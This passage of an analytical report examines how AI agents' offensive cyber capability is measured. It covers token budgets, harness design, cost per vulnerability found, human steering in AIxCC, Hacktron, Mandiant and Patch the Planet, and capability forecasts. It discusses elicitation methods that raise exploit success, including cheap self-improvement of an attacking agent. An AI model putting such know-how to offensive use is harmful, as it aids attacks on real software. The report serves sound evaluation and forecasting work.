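where b is the gain from each doubling. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of runs with one million tokens and gains 10 points with each doubling. If every run uses its full budget, the cost of a success is as follows:

| Invented data: tokens per run | Success rate | Tokens spent per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10% | 10 million |
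| 2 million | 20% | 10 million |
| 4 million | 30% | 13 million |
| 8 million | 40% | 20 million |

At very small budgets, the average cost per success is high because hardly any run succeeds. Once the success rate exceeds the gain from doubling the budget, each further doubling raises the average cost per success. AISI and Irregular found this U-shaped curve on their difficult tasks and suggest using its lowest point to choose a budget. That suits someone who wants many successes cheaply, but a defender may need to spend well past that point because the flaws that take longest to find may also matter.

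The average cost per solved puzzle also understates the cost of the last few successes. When Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $0.80 to $2.10, its success rate on Cybench rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. By their accounting, the average cost per solved puzzle rose from $1.03 to $1.45, but the four additional puzzles cost about $4.60 each. DeepSeek was slightly cheaper per solved puzzle than GPT-5.5 at the lower cap but more expensive at the higher one, and GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles in either case.

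Comparing models at a single point on the curve can also rank the wrong one first. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model. It then kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. A test that ended at step 7 would have ranked GLM-5.2 first.

Changing the harness can shift the whole curve of success rate against token budget or make it steeper. A harness that removes useless calls may halve the tokens the model needs to reach any given success rate. One that helps the model keep track of a long investigation may improve results only in long runs. Suppose that with one million tokens, harness P has a success rate of 20% and harness Q has 10%, and that each doubling of the budget adds 5 percentage points for P and 8 for Q. P is still ahead at 8 million tokens, 35% to 34%, but Q is ahead at 16 million,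 42% to 40%.

| Invented data: budget per run | Harness P | Harness Q | Gain from choosing Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | 27% | 21% | −6 points |
| 10 million tokens | 37% | 37% | 0 |
| 50 million tokens | 48% | 55% | +7 points |

Careful ablations with the same model could produce both results, even though Q appears to harm performance in one and help it in the other. A claim about how much a harness contributes therefore needs to specify the budget.

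AISI's harness compresses the history of a run so the model can continue after its context window would have filled up. Without this compression, the curves might have flattened much earlier. AISI says it can't precisely separate the contributions of the harness and the model, although models given the same type of harness differed in how well they used a large budget.

Two systems with the same total budget can divide it very differently between runs. AISI's *More compute, more capability* distinguishes one long attempt from several short ones. A budget of 50 million tokens allows a single run of that length or 20 runs of 2.5 million. No model completed the 32-step attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all 20 short runs would probably have failed. The short runs might do better on an easy task where agents often start badly. Testers should therefore publish the cap on each run as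 well as the total.

AISI says its usual cap of 2.5 million tokens and its simple harness artificially lower success rates but keep the tasks hard enough to compare models. If performance is still rising at the cap, as AISI found with Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the score is a lower bound on what the system could achieve with more tokens.

More spending helps less where an agent can't easily check its work. Kassianik and colleagues also had agents investigate a recorded cyberattack by searching through security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score on this task only from 73.0% to 73.9%. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which studied general knowledge and mathematics tasks, found that voting among several answers and having a model revise its own answer rarely justified their cost. Even when a harness feature improves accuracy, spending the same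 money on more runs without it can work better.

### The cost of the Mythos Preview searches

Carlini and colleagues disclosed several costs for Anthropic's searches with Mythos Preview, which cover different amounts of work.

| Work | Disclosed cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 runs on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| The one OpenBSD run that found that flaw | Under $50 | The 27-year-old flaw |
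| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several flaws, including some in other video formats |
| One Linux exploit, starting from a known flaw | Under $1,000 | A working exploit after half a day |

The relevant budget for OpenBSD is the full $20,000, because nobody could have picked out the $50 run beforehand. But attributing all of it to the 27-year-old flaw would overstate the cost of finding that flaw, because the same runs found other things. If "several dozen" findings means 40, the average is about $500 per finding. Carlini and colleagues don't report how many were confirmed, so the cost per confirmed finding could be considerably higher.

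The exploit's $1,000 price similarly covers only one successful attempt. Mythos Preview chose 40 known Linux flaws from a list of 100 and tried to exploit each one, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. If just over half succeeded and failures cost as much as successes, each working exploit would have cost a little under $2,000 on average. Several thousand scans of the Linux kernel also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Mythos Preview couldn't exploit any of them remotely. Carlini and colleagues don't give the cost of those scans, and with no successes there is no cost per remote exploit to calculate.

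The disclosed sums exclude the salaries of Anthropic's researchers and the fees of its outside reviewers. Fort compares the tens of thousands of dollars Anthropic quoted with AISLE's total of less than $100, the lowest rival figure, but that total covers only model use. AISLE's staff also reviewed the top 30 to 40 candidates. If each review took an hour and staff time cost $100 an hour, the reviews would have cost about $3,500. The two searches also found different bugs, so even complete cost figures wouldn't show which system could find the same bugs for less.

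Fort's claim that GPT-5.4-nano is about 100 times cheaper than Mythos is based on prices per token, and he marks the Mythos price as speculative. Carlini and colleagues disclosed the dollar cost of their searches but not the token counts, so readers cannot recalculate the cost at another token price.

Such a figure can quickly go out of date, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's May 2026 price list gives $1.74 per million tokens for new input and $0.0145 for cached input, which is text the provider processed in an earlier call. Agents resend much of their history at every step, so caching greatly reduces the cost. At those prices, 100 million input tokens would cost $174 if none were cached and $1.45 if all were. Two months later, AISI estimated $1.19 for a run of 100 million tokens, less than even the fully cached price in May. The same work had become cheaper without any change to the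 model or the harness. A cost comparison therefore needs the date, the prices and separate counts of new input, cached input and output tokens.

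## Accounting for human help

Even a full account of prices and tokens leaves out what people told the system. In a minute, an expert can type a sentence that saves an agent days of searching and adds almost nothing to the bill. Human help can change different things depending on when people give it.

| When people help | What they do | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Choose the target, describe the threats it faces, write the prompt, prepare a build the agent can test | Which code and which kinds of flaw the agent considers |
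| During the run | Give hints, correct mistakes, restart a stuck agent, decide when to stop | Whether the agent leaves a dead end, and how long it searches |
| After the run | Discard false reports, prove the real ones, rate their severity, choose what to publish | How many candidates become findings, and which ones outsiders hear about |

Human help after a run can make a poor list of reports look like a good one, though it can't add a flaw that the system missed. If reviewers discard 95 of 100 reports and publish the other five, the system will seem always right to outsiders.

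A claim of autonomy should cover the whole series of runs, because people can also steer an agent between runs. If an engineer lets an agent work alone overnight, then reads the results and rewrites the prompt for the next night, nobody has intervened during either run, but the engineer has used the first run's results to steer the second.

Steering means directing a particular search. Expertise written into the harness in advance also comes from people, but the harness can reuse it without anyone present. An engineer who tells an agent to check how one login program behaves behind another server is steering. If the engineer adds that check to a list the harness works through for every web application, it becomes part of the harness. A tester can find out whether the check is general expertise or only a stored hint by trying it on targets its author didn't have in mind, as Provos did with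 his revised prompts.

### A competition without operators

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that autonomously find and repair flaws in open-source software. Trail of Bits (2025), a security firm whose system came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final in *SoK*, using the seven systems' code and the organisers' records. Some of these researchers had competed in the final or helped to organise it. The systems worked unattended for about 143 hours. The scored challenges came from 24 real C and Java projects and contained 63 known flaws. The organisers had written most of these flaws, modelling them on past vulnerabilities.

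Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25.

Each of the seven AIxCC teams could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the total for all teams at $359,000, including $82,000 for language models, and the cost per successful task at about $152. A successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's report or a bundle linking these. Dividing the total by the 79 distinct flaws (54 planted and 25 real) gives about $4,500 per flaw, though the money also paid for patches. At $152 each, the total would pay for about 2,400 successful tasks, or 30 per distinct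 flaw, so the $152 figure must count the same flaws many times. Neither the $152 nor the $4,500 includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

The systems still contained the teams' knowledge after people had stopped working on them. Five teams had collected test inputs from public databases before the final, which gave their fuzzers a starting point. Four gave their agents written guidance on how to trigger particular kinds of flaw. Trail of Bits used its engineers' experience to divide the job into fixed steps, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models because it believed mid-priced ones could handle well-defined steps.

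The teams could also correct their systems before the scored round. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, describes three earlier unscored rounds that used different challenges in the same format, so the teams could fix whatever broke.

The organisers helped too, by providing test drivers, small programs that pass a fuzzer's input to chosen functions in a library. (Security engineers also call these harnesses.) Five challenges without drivers didn't count towards the score. *From Harness to Vulnerability*, by the winners, Team Atlanta, explains that one of their agents reads the driver to choose which functions to examine, so it can't pick out important functions that the driver doesn't expose.

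To see how much ordinary fuzzing could do with these drivers, Zhang and colleagues ran parallel fuzzers without a language model. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They had a hint, because they ran only on drivers that could reach a known flaw. They might have found fewer in the same time if they had needed to try every driver. The competing systems found 22 flaws that these fuzzers missed. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with much of that advantage, but didn't test this by removing the models from the systems.

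The ban on operators also made reliability part of the test. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to systems that broke down. One team's system stopped working after its main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and nobody was allowed to repair it. Its low score is weak evidence of how well it could have found flaws if an operator had been there to restart it.

After the final, DARPA paid the teams to use their systems on important software, and this time people helped by proposing targets and working with maintainers. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities by the programme's end in March 2026. That total reflects the work of both the systems and their developers, so it isn't directly comparable to the result from the final.

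### A follow-up about proxies

Hacktron's original search of oauth2-proxy was nearly the opposite case. A professional researcher directed Claude Code for one to two days, using about $200 in tokens. Hacktron had a person direct the search so that it could later compare models on flaws its own pipeline hadn't found.

In the opening prompt, the researcher told the agent to make five passes through the code and to write notes after each so that it wouldn't repeat itself. The agent was also to look for realistic ways to bypass the login and to keep working while the researcher slept. An expert wrote the prompt, but much of it would suit any program that handles logins.

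The follow-up was much more specific. The researcher asked for another pass devoted to "weird proxies" and combinations of servers that might let someone in without logging in, and attached links to a collection of notes and a set of slides about proxies that behave unexpectedly.

Both flaws fit this line of attack. One depends on a second server, and the other involves a forged header of the kind proxies use to pass on the address a visitor requested. But Hacktron's account of the session doesn't separate what the agent found before the follow-up from what it found afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the follow-up led to either discovery.

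The follow-up gave the agent an extra pass as well as the researcher's knowledge of proxies, so repeating the search without it wouldn't show which one mattered. A fair control would use the original prompt and add a sixth pass with no particular subject. If the agent still found the flaws, the researcher's knowledge of proxies wasn't necessary.

Hacktron's automated pipeline later found both flaws without anyone naming a line of attack during the run, which suggests that a person doesn't have to supply the idea each time. But the pipeline is a different harness, and it adds information from documentation and configuration files to its prompts. The researcher's knowledge may have been unnecessary, or Hacktron may have built a substitute for it. Hacktron says this workflow has no human operator, but people still review some findings before clients see them.

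### What one sentence can save

A short hint can matter more than anything else in a search, as in this invented example. Suppose a program has 400 places where a flaw might be, and an agent knows ten kinds of flaw to look for. That makes 4,000 combinations, one of which is a real flaw. The agent has $200 and checks combinations in random order at $1 each. If it reaches the real flaw, it has an 80% chance of recognising it. An expert then tells the agent which of the ten kinds to look for.

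| Invented data | No hint | Expert names the kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations to search | 4,000 | 400 |
| Chance of reaching the right one with $200 | 5% | 50% |
| Chance of finding the flaw with $200 | 4% | 40% |
| Budget needed for a 40% chance | $2,000 | $200 |

The hint removes 90% of the search, even though it doesn't give the flaw's location. Without it, the agent would need to spend $2,000 instead of $200 for the same chance of success. A report that listed only the model's name and the $200 would make the model look ten times as good at searching as it was.

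The expert's hint made no difference if the agent would have started with the right kind of flaw anyway. Rerunning the agent without the hint can test this, but one failure is weak evidence because the agent fails 60% of the time even with the hint. Six failures in a row are stronger evidence, since they would occur about 5% of the time if the hint made no difference and 78% of the time if it raised the chance of success from 4% to 40%.

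The AI Cyber Challenge provides some evidence about the effect of hints. In 32 of the 48 scored challenges, the systems were told that any planted flaw would be in a recent change to the code. The changes with planted flaws were between 163 and 1,407 lines long, while the projects ranged up to 4.9 million lines. These 32 challenges contained 30 of the 63 known flaws, but they accounted for 15 of the 22 flaws that the systems found and ordinary fuzzing missed. The hint evidently helped the language models, although the flaws in the two groups may also have differed in other ways. A developer checking a new change would already have the same information, so a result that depends on this hint may still be useful in practice.

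### Consultants before and after the agents

Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, uses people at the start and end of the process in its Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness, described in Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026). Agents first study the code and draft a threat model, a description of who might attack the program and how. A consultant checks the threat model before the analysis continues. The consultant also sets the minimum confidence the agents must have in a suspected flaw for the harness to pursue it.

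Several agents then judge each suspected flaw, and another weighs their verdicts. Consultants try to reproduce the remaining flaws and discard any they can't. Google says the harness found more than 100 real critical vulnerabilities in two days during one investigation into stolen source code. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* is another headline that credits only the agents.

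Google doesn't give the consultants' hours. If reproducing a flaw took half an hour, 100 flaws would take 50 hours, which is more than one person could work in two days. Either several people shared the work, each check took less time, or some checks took place outside the two days.

Mandiant's consultants also supplied much of the agents' built-in expertise by writing rules for particular programming languages, software frameworks and kinds of vulnerability. The rules count as built-in because they are part of the harness and apply to any suitable project. Google added them to catch flaws that the agents had missed, but says they improved "precision", which normally means fewer false alarms. It publishes no figures for either effect. Mandiant could run the harness with and without the rules on its own test programs, which contain planted flaws. It could also record how often consultants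 change a threat model and what the harness finds with the unchanged version.

### Patch the Planet

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits started Patch the Planet, which pairs security engineers with open-source maintainers. The engineers use OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reproduced and assessed every security issue by hand before a maintainer saw it. They also removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and wrote patches.

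Patch the Planet's first week produced 64 pull requests (proposed code changes) and 51 public issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). A press report, *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs*, says 25 engineers took part in the five-day opening sprint. That is up to 125 person-days of expert work, or about one per public item. This comparison is rough because many reports were private and some pull requests added tests or features, but it gives a better idea of the effort than the number of findings alone.

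The project page, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, later listed 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and 472 accepted patches. It also quotes maintainers who found these reports much better than the AI-generated ones they usually receive. Trail of Bits chose the quotations, and reports that an engineer has checked should be better than unchecked ones. The companies don't say how many candidates the engineers rejected, so we can't tell from the totals how accurate the agents were without the engineers.

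Trail of Bits says that finding bugs is now the easy part, and that the hard part is confirming them, judging their severity and getting them fixed. Without guidance, models tend to rate every flaw as critical. People can reduce this later work by writing documentation before the run. When the maintainers of one Python cryptography library had written down which attacks it was meant to resist, the agents produced far fewer false reports for people to rule out afterwards.

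The search of zlib, a widely used compression library, shows how hard it can be to call a run autonomous. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes how engineers gave the model a kind of bug to look for and strict rules for what counted as a valid finding, but didn't tell it what method to use. The model decided that reading such heavily reviewed code was a poor use of tokens and built a set of fuzzing tests instead. When it found a crash that real programs would almost never trigger, it set the crash aside and continued without human intervention. Trail of Bits estimates that an expert would have needed two to three weeks to build the tests, though nobody did the work by hand for comparison.

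OpenAI's description of the same fuzzing work mentions repeated runs and says that engineers refined the prompts. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that in its audit of zlib, the agent kept returning to the same part of the code. When the engineers told it to cover more of the library, it concentrated on coverage and found fewer interesting bugs. They then got much better results by having Codex pick five promising areas, giving each its own session, and leaving a sixth session free to look elsewhere. So an individual run may have needed no help, even though the audit as a whole depended on engineers who could see what was going wrong.

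More detailed help wasn't always better. When engineers gave Codex the exact cause of a known bug and asked for similar ones, it found nothing. When they described the general kind of bug in a single sentence, it found nine that they reported, three of which maintainers had already fixed. Trail of Bits thinks the exact cause made the search too narrow. It doesn't report repeated trials, so luck may explain part of the difference. Still, a record of human help should include help that made the results worse.

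The engineers later built some of their steering into their tools. They noticed that Codex would skip parts of a codebase even when told to read all of it, so they built a program that tracks which lines Codex has read. One engineer, Kevin Valerio, built a pipeline for the Rust compiler that starts a separate agent for each past bug that Rust's maintainers had labelled critical. Each agent gets a one-sentence description of the bug and looks for a similar security flaw. Two models then check the result, and a person reviews whatever they both accept. Every Rust bug that Trail of Bits submitted came from this pipeline. Valerio didn't have to direct each agent, but the pipeline still relied on his design and on the maintainers' judgement of which bugs were critical.

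### A record of interventions

A useful record lists each intervention with the time it took, the information it added, and whether a rerun without it succeeds. A record for Hacktron's search would look like this, based on what the company disclosed.

| Stage | Intervention | Information added | Rerun without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Chose oauth2-proxy | This program is worth searching | Not reported |
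| Before | Wrote the opening prompt and supplied an extra skill file | Look for login bypasses, in five documented passes | Not reported |
| During | Asked for another pass on unusual proxies | Look at combinations of servers, using two references | Not reported |
| After | Reported two flaws | These findings are real and worth fixing | Not applicable |

All four together took one to two days. Separate times would show whether the researcher spent most of that time thinking of the follow-up or checking the agent's reports, which matters to anyone who wants to automate part of the work.

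The information column should quote the person's words, because a summary such as "minor guidance" could describe either "keep going" or the name of the vulnerable function. It should also note what the person already knew about the flaw. Prompt length is a poor measure of human help. One Trail of Bits engineer wrote a short request for a critical flaw in kubernetes-client that a remote attacker could exploit, and Codex expanded it into a long prompt that listed the code to examine first and the attacks that didn't count. Only the engineer's request and the threat model behind it were human help.

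The last column takes the most work to fill in. A team can start with interventions that gave the agent information about the target, since restarting an agent after a power cut doesn't tell it where to look. Each rerun should use the same model, harness and budget, and start from the point just before the intervention. The team should also rerun the search with all the hints removed at once, because one hint can make up for the loss of another, just as one part of a harness can.

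Reruns don't suit help that comes after the search. For triage, the record should give the number of candidates reviewers received, the number they accepted and the hours they spent. An outsider could then work out how useful the list would be to someone without expert reviewers.

### Who could repeat the result

One could object that any line between the person and the tool is arbitrary, since people wrote the harness, the prompts and the model's training documents. The same sentence about proxies counts as steering if a researcher types it during a search, but as part of the harness if the researcher saved it in a file the day before, even though the flaw and the model are identical in both cases.

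There is no natural boundary, but the distinction still matters for judging who could repeat the result. Somebody who knows nothing about proxies can use the sentence if it is in a file that anyone can download, but if it exists only in the researcher's head, others need that researcher or someone with similar knowledge. The AI Cyber Challenge systems contain a lot of expertise, but DARPA required the teams to release them as open source, so other people can use that expertise without having it themselves. They still need enough skill and computing power to run the systems, which the teams built for large groups of rented machines.

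Trail of Bits has given two different answers on whether finding vulnerabilities with AI still takes expertise. On 2 July it wrote that the expertise barrier that kept most attackers from building custom fuzzing tests "is gone". On 28 July it wrote that good results still depend on an expert who knows where to look and can tell whether a finding is valid. Both could be true, because the model built the tests for zlib while the engineers specified the kind of bug to look for and the rules for judging it. Trail of Bits could measure how much the engineers' contributions mattered by giving the same model and budget to people without security experience, some with the engineers' prompts and some without.

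Separating the consultants' contribution from the harness's matters less to a company that hires Mandiant and gets both. The company can compare the total price with the number of real flaws found, and has little reason to ask which contributed more until it considers running the harness without the consultants.

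## What attribution changes in forecasts of cyber capability

A company that hires Mandiant can ignore the question of credit, but somebody forecasting next year's systems can't, because models, harnesses and budgets improve at different rates. A fixed-harness forecast predicts what the next model will do in a given harness. A best-system forecast predicts what the best available pairing of model and harness will do at a given date. If S(X, H, b) is the score of model X in harness H with budget b, then at date t:

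fixed-harness score = highest S(X, H₀, b) over the models available at t

best-system score = highest S(X, H, b) over the models and harnesses available at t

A team that already owns a harness needs the fixed-harness forecast. R&D World reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, regards the harness as the lasting asset, and that organisations with a similar harness can expect their results to jump with each better model. Someone deciding how fast to patch software against attackers needs the best-system forecast, because attackers can change both the model and the harness.

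Suppose the longest task that systems can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, grew from 1 hour to 8 in the past year. Suppose also that better models account for a factor of four and a better harness for a factor of two.

| Invented data: longest task the best system completes | Now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models keep improving fourfold a year, harness gain was one-time | 8 hours | 32 hours | 128 hours |
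| Models keep improving fourfold and harnesses twofold a year | 8 hours | 64 hours | 512 hours |

Extrapolating the eightfold growth gives 64 hours for next year, which is double the true figure if the harness gain was one-time. Extrapolating only the model's fourfold growth gives 32 hours, which is half the true figure if harness gains recur. After two years, either forecast would be off by a factor of four. For a team that keeps today's harness, 32 hours is the right forecast for next year whether or not harness gains recur.

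The example assumes that the better harness doubles the task length for every model. If the harness helps newer models less, a forecaster can't multiply the two factors.

### Both forecasts for the same benchmarks

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) makes both a "low-elicitation" and a "high-elicitation" forecast. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, budget and harness to get a model to show what it can do. The low-elicitation forecast uses results from 17 models run in one simple harness, with a command line, Python and a file editor, and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens per run. The high-elicitation forecast also uses the best scores from public leaderboards.

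| Forecast made in February 2025 | Simple harness | Best public harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score in January 2026 | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench score in January 2026 | 55% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified reaches 90% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench reaches 90% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

The choice of harness moves the forecast date for reaching 90% by 22 months on SWE-bench Verified and by six months on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. Pimpale and colleagues think the Cybench gap is smaller because people had put far less work into eliciting good results on it. A small gap between forecasts for different harnesses can therefore reflect too little work on elicitation rather than a limit on what a harness can add.

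The data for the high-elicitation forecast also include scores from the simple harness, so it does not purely forecast the best systems' performance. The method uses a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, and then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score. It does not account for harness improvements separately. If the newer models in the data also had better harnesses, the method attributes the whole improvement to the models, and extrapolating the fitted curve assumes that harnesses will keep improving in step with them.

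GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, solved 94.1% of Cybench in tests by Kassianik and colleagues, so models probably reached 90% months earlier than either central forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models use more computation for reasoning.

### A developer's score as a lower bound

When a company tests a new model and publishes the score, there is a simple argument for treating that score as a lower bound on what the model will eventually do:

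1. The score depends on elicitation as well as on the model.
2. People outside the company may be better at elicitation than its own testers.
3. Harnesses keep improving after the model's release.

In a narrow sense, the conclusion holds without these premises. A system that has solved a task can solve it, so the best achievable score is at least the published one, apart from luck. The premises still matter because they suggest how much higher it might be.

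The bound also applies only to that test. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through one might do worse against a real company.

The first premise is well supported. Riegler and colleagues describe offensive capability as a property of the model, the harness and the evaluation protocol together. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes how its staff spent two weeks improving the harness around one leading model, changing its prompts, command-line tool and handling of long tasks. The success rate on security tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same cap of 2.5 million tokens. AISI's best harness also reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed.

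The 10-point gain may be partly specific to the tasks. AISI reports in its text that the score rose on its development set, but in a caption that staff tuned the harness on a separate development set. If they tuned and measured on the same tasks, some of the gain might disappear on new ones.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. The premise holds if even one outsider succeeds, and a popular model has many users. AISI says it may underestimate what models can do because it often can't train them further, doesn't use as much compute as possible and doesn't always build a special harness. But a developer knows how it trained the model, can switch off safeguards and can pay for very long runs. If the developer also restricts access, few outsiders can try. The premise is most convincing for open-weight models, which anyone can modify.

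For the third premise, the size of the gain depends on the harness the developer used at release. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness of Pimpale and colleagues and 62.2% in the best public harness known to use it. A developer that published the 33% would have understated the model's performance by about 29 points, compared with about 2 points for a developer that published 60%. Similarly, AgentFlow's redesigned harness scored 49 points higher than the weak harness it started from, but only 3 points higher than the best existing competitor.

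The model can also change after its announcement while keeping its name. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the earlier version. That difference could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also completed another simulated attack that no model had completed before. Someone who recorded only the model's name might credit these gains to better elicitation.

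A similar problem affects comparisons between products. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes hacking puzzles that novices found very difficult, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. Novices can now solve all of them with an agent such as Claude Code. This is useful evidence about the best available system, but both the model and the harness had changed. Running an August 2025 model in today's Claude Code would show how much of the gain came from replacing a chat window with an agent.

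### What $36 of computing added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much an attacker could improve an agent with a small, fixed budget. They allowed eight hours on one H100, a graphics processor used for AI, which cost less than $36. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model, and had no outside help, so the same model had to propose any improvements. They tried five methods:

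| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Repeat the attempt | Budget |
| Allow more steps in each attempt | Budget |
| Rewrite the task prompt after each failure | Harness |
| Redesign the agent's workflow | Harness |
| Train the model on the agent's successful runs | Model |

The original agent solved 58% of 36 test puzzles from a competition for high-school students. Rewriting the prompt gave the best result within the budget. It raised the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline, to above 81%, or about eight more puzzles.

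This figure overstates the harness's share because the baseline allowed one attempt, while the improved agent could try repeatedly. The harness did contribute something, since Wei and colleagues found that rewriting the prompt worked better than simply retrying.

The method also requires that the agent can start again and can tell when it has succeeded. A puzzle with a secret string meets both conditions. A login page that locks after several failures limits retries, so an attacker would have to improve the agent beforehand, for example by redesigning the workflow or training the model. Wei and colleagues found that both tend to need a lot of computing. Searching downloaded code for memory errors is closer to the puzzle, because the searcher can rerun the program freely and a detector can confirm a crash.

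The experiment is good evidence that a score from one attempt can be far below what a little more effort would achieve. But it used a modest model on fairly easy puzzles, so the 40% figure shouldn't be applied to the strongest models of 2026.

### Whether newer models need less harness

Fixed-harness and best-system forecasts would converge if better models gradually made harnesses unnecessary. AISI compared SWE-bench results from a minimal harness with those from the best outside harness. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the average success rate by almost 40%, and it has since shown signs of closing.

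AISI warns that the benchmark may be running out of difficult tasks, or that harness builders may not have caught up with the newest models. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink near the top of the scale. Halving the failures adds 40 points to a score of 20% but only 10 points to a score of 80%.

Larger budgets seem to have the opposite effect. AISI and Irregular found that, with a harness that compressed the history, newer models made better use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size than older models did.

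*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, without requiring special skill from the operator. Across seven models released over 18 months, each generation outperformed the previous one at the same token limit. The study therefore separates the gain from newer models from the gain from using more tokens.

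Newer models may thus need less guidance in prompts about what to do next, but gain more from harness features, such as memory, that let them work for a long time.

### Harness gains that move into the model

A harness gain can also turn into a model gain through training. Wei and colleagues collected 33 successful runs from their agent and trained the model on them. After five passes through these runs, the model did better on puzzles outside that set, whatever the number of attempts. Ten passes made its answers less varied, which reduced the benefit of repeated attempts.

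The experiment tested the trained model in the same harness, so it doesn't show that the model no longer needed the harness. But a developer could use an elaborate harness to produce successful runs on hard tasks, then train its next model on those runs. The new model might then be able to do in a plain harness what the old model could do only with the elaborate one.

| Invented data: longest task completed | Plain harness | Guiding harness |
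|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| New model, trained on guided runs | 2 hours | 2 hours |

The new model doubles the task length from 1 hour to 2 in the plain harness, and the guiding harness does the same for the old model. A forecaster who multiplied these gains would expect the new model to complete 4-hour tasks in the guiding harness. It completes only 2-hour tasks there, because both gains come from the same guidance. Testing the new model in both harnesses would reveal the mistake.

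In such a case, the best-system series rises first and the fixed-harness series catches up a generation later. AISI's SWE-bench results don't show it catching up that quickly, since historically even the strongest new models in a minimal harness failed to match the previous generation's best agent.

### How fast the length of cyber tasks doubles

AISI's trend estimates use a method developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Testers estimate how long each task would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%. This length is the model's time horizon. The table shows what AISI has disclosed about its two doubling times and its estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

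| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Open-weight lag of 4 to 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of estimate | November 2025 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
| Harness | No version given | Simple agent harness | No special tuning for open models |
| Budget | Not given with the estimate | 2.5 million tokens per task | 2.5 million tokens per attempt on short tasks, 100 million per run on simulated networks |
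| Reliability | 50% and 80% | 80% | Average success rate or steps completed, with no set threshold |

A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9 times. The 8-month figure, which AISI called an upper bound, came from a series going back to early 2023. The 4.7-month figure covers only the period since late 2024, when models that reason at length appeared, so the change in the estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up that much in three months.

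Changing the starting date alone can have an effect of this size. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time, at 50% reliability, of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement with AISI's shorter figure is reassuring because Lyptus ran its own study with ten security professionals. AISI also found that its estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model it left out.

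The level of a trend is much less certain than its slope. In *extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls measuring a horizon of 6 minutes at 50% reliability for the best models in June 2025, with a doubling time of about 5 months. AISI put the horizon at over an hour by mid-2025, also at 50%. Peters allowed only one attempt per task and lists this as a limitation, but the tasks and the estimates of human time differed too. A difference in level can be converted into time:

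months = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two levels)

At a 5-month doubling time, a tenfold difference equals nearly 17 months of progress. Two forecasters who agree on the pace of progress could still differ by well over a year on when systems will reach a given level.

AISI's 4.7 months is close to a fixed-harness estimate, since it keeps the token cap constant and the harness simple. If these limits understate every model's ability by the same factor, the best-system series is higher but doubles just as fast. If the factor changes over time, the growth rates add:

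1 / best-system doubling time = 1 / fixed-harness doubling time + 1 / doubling time of the gap

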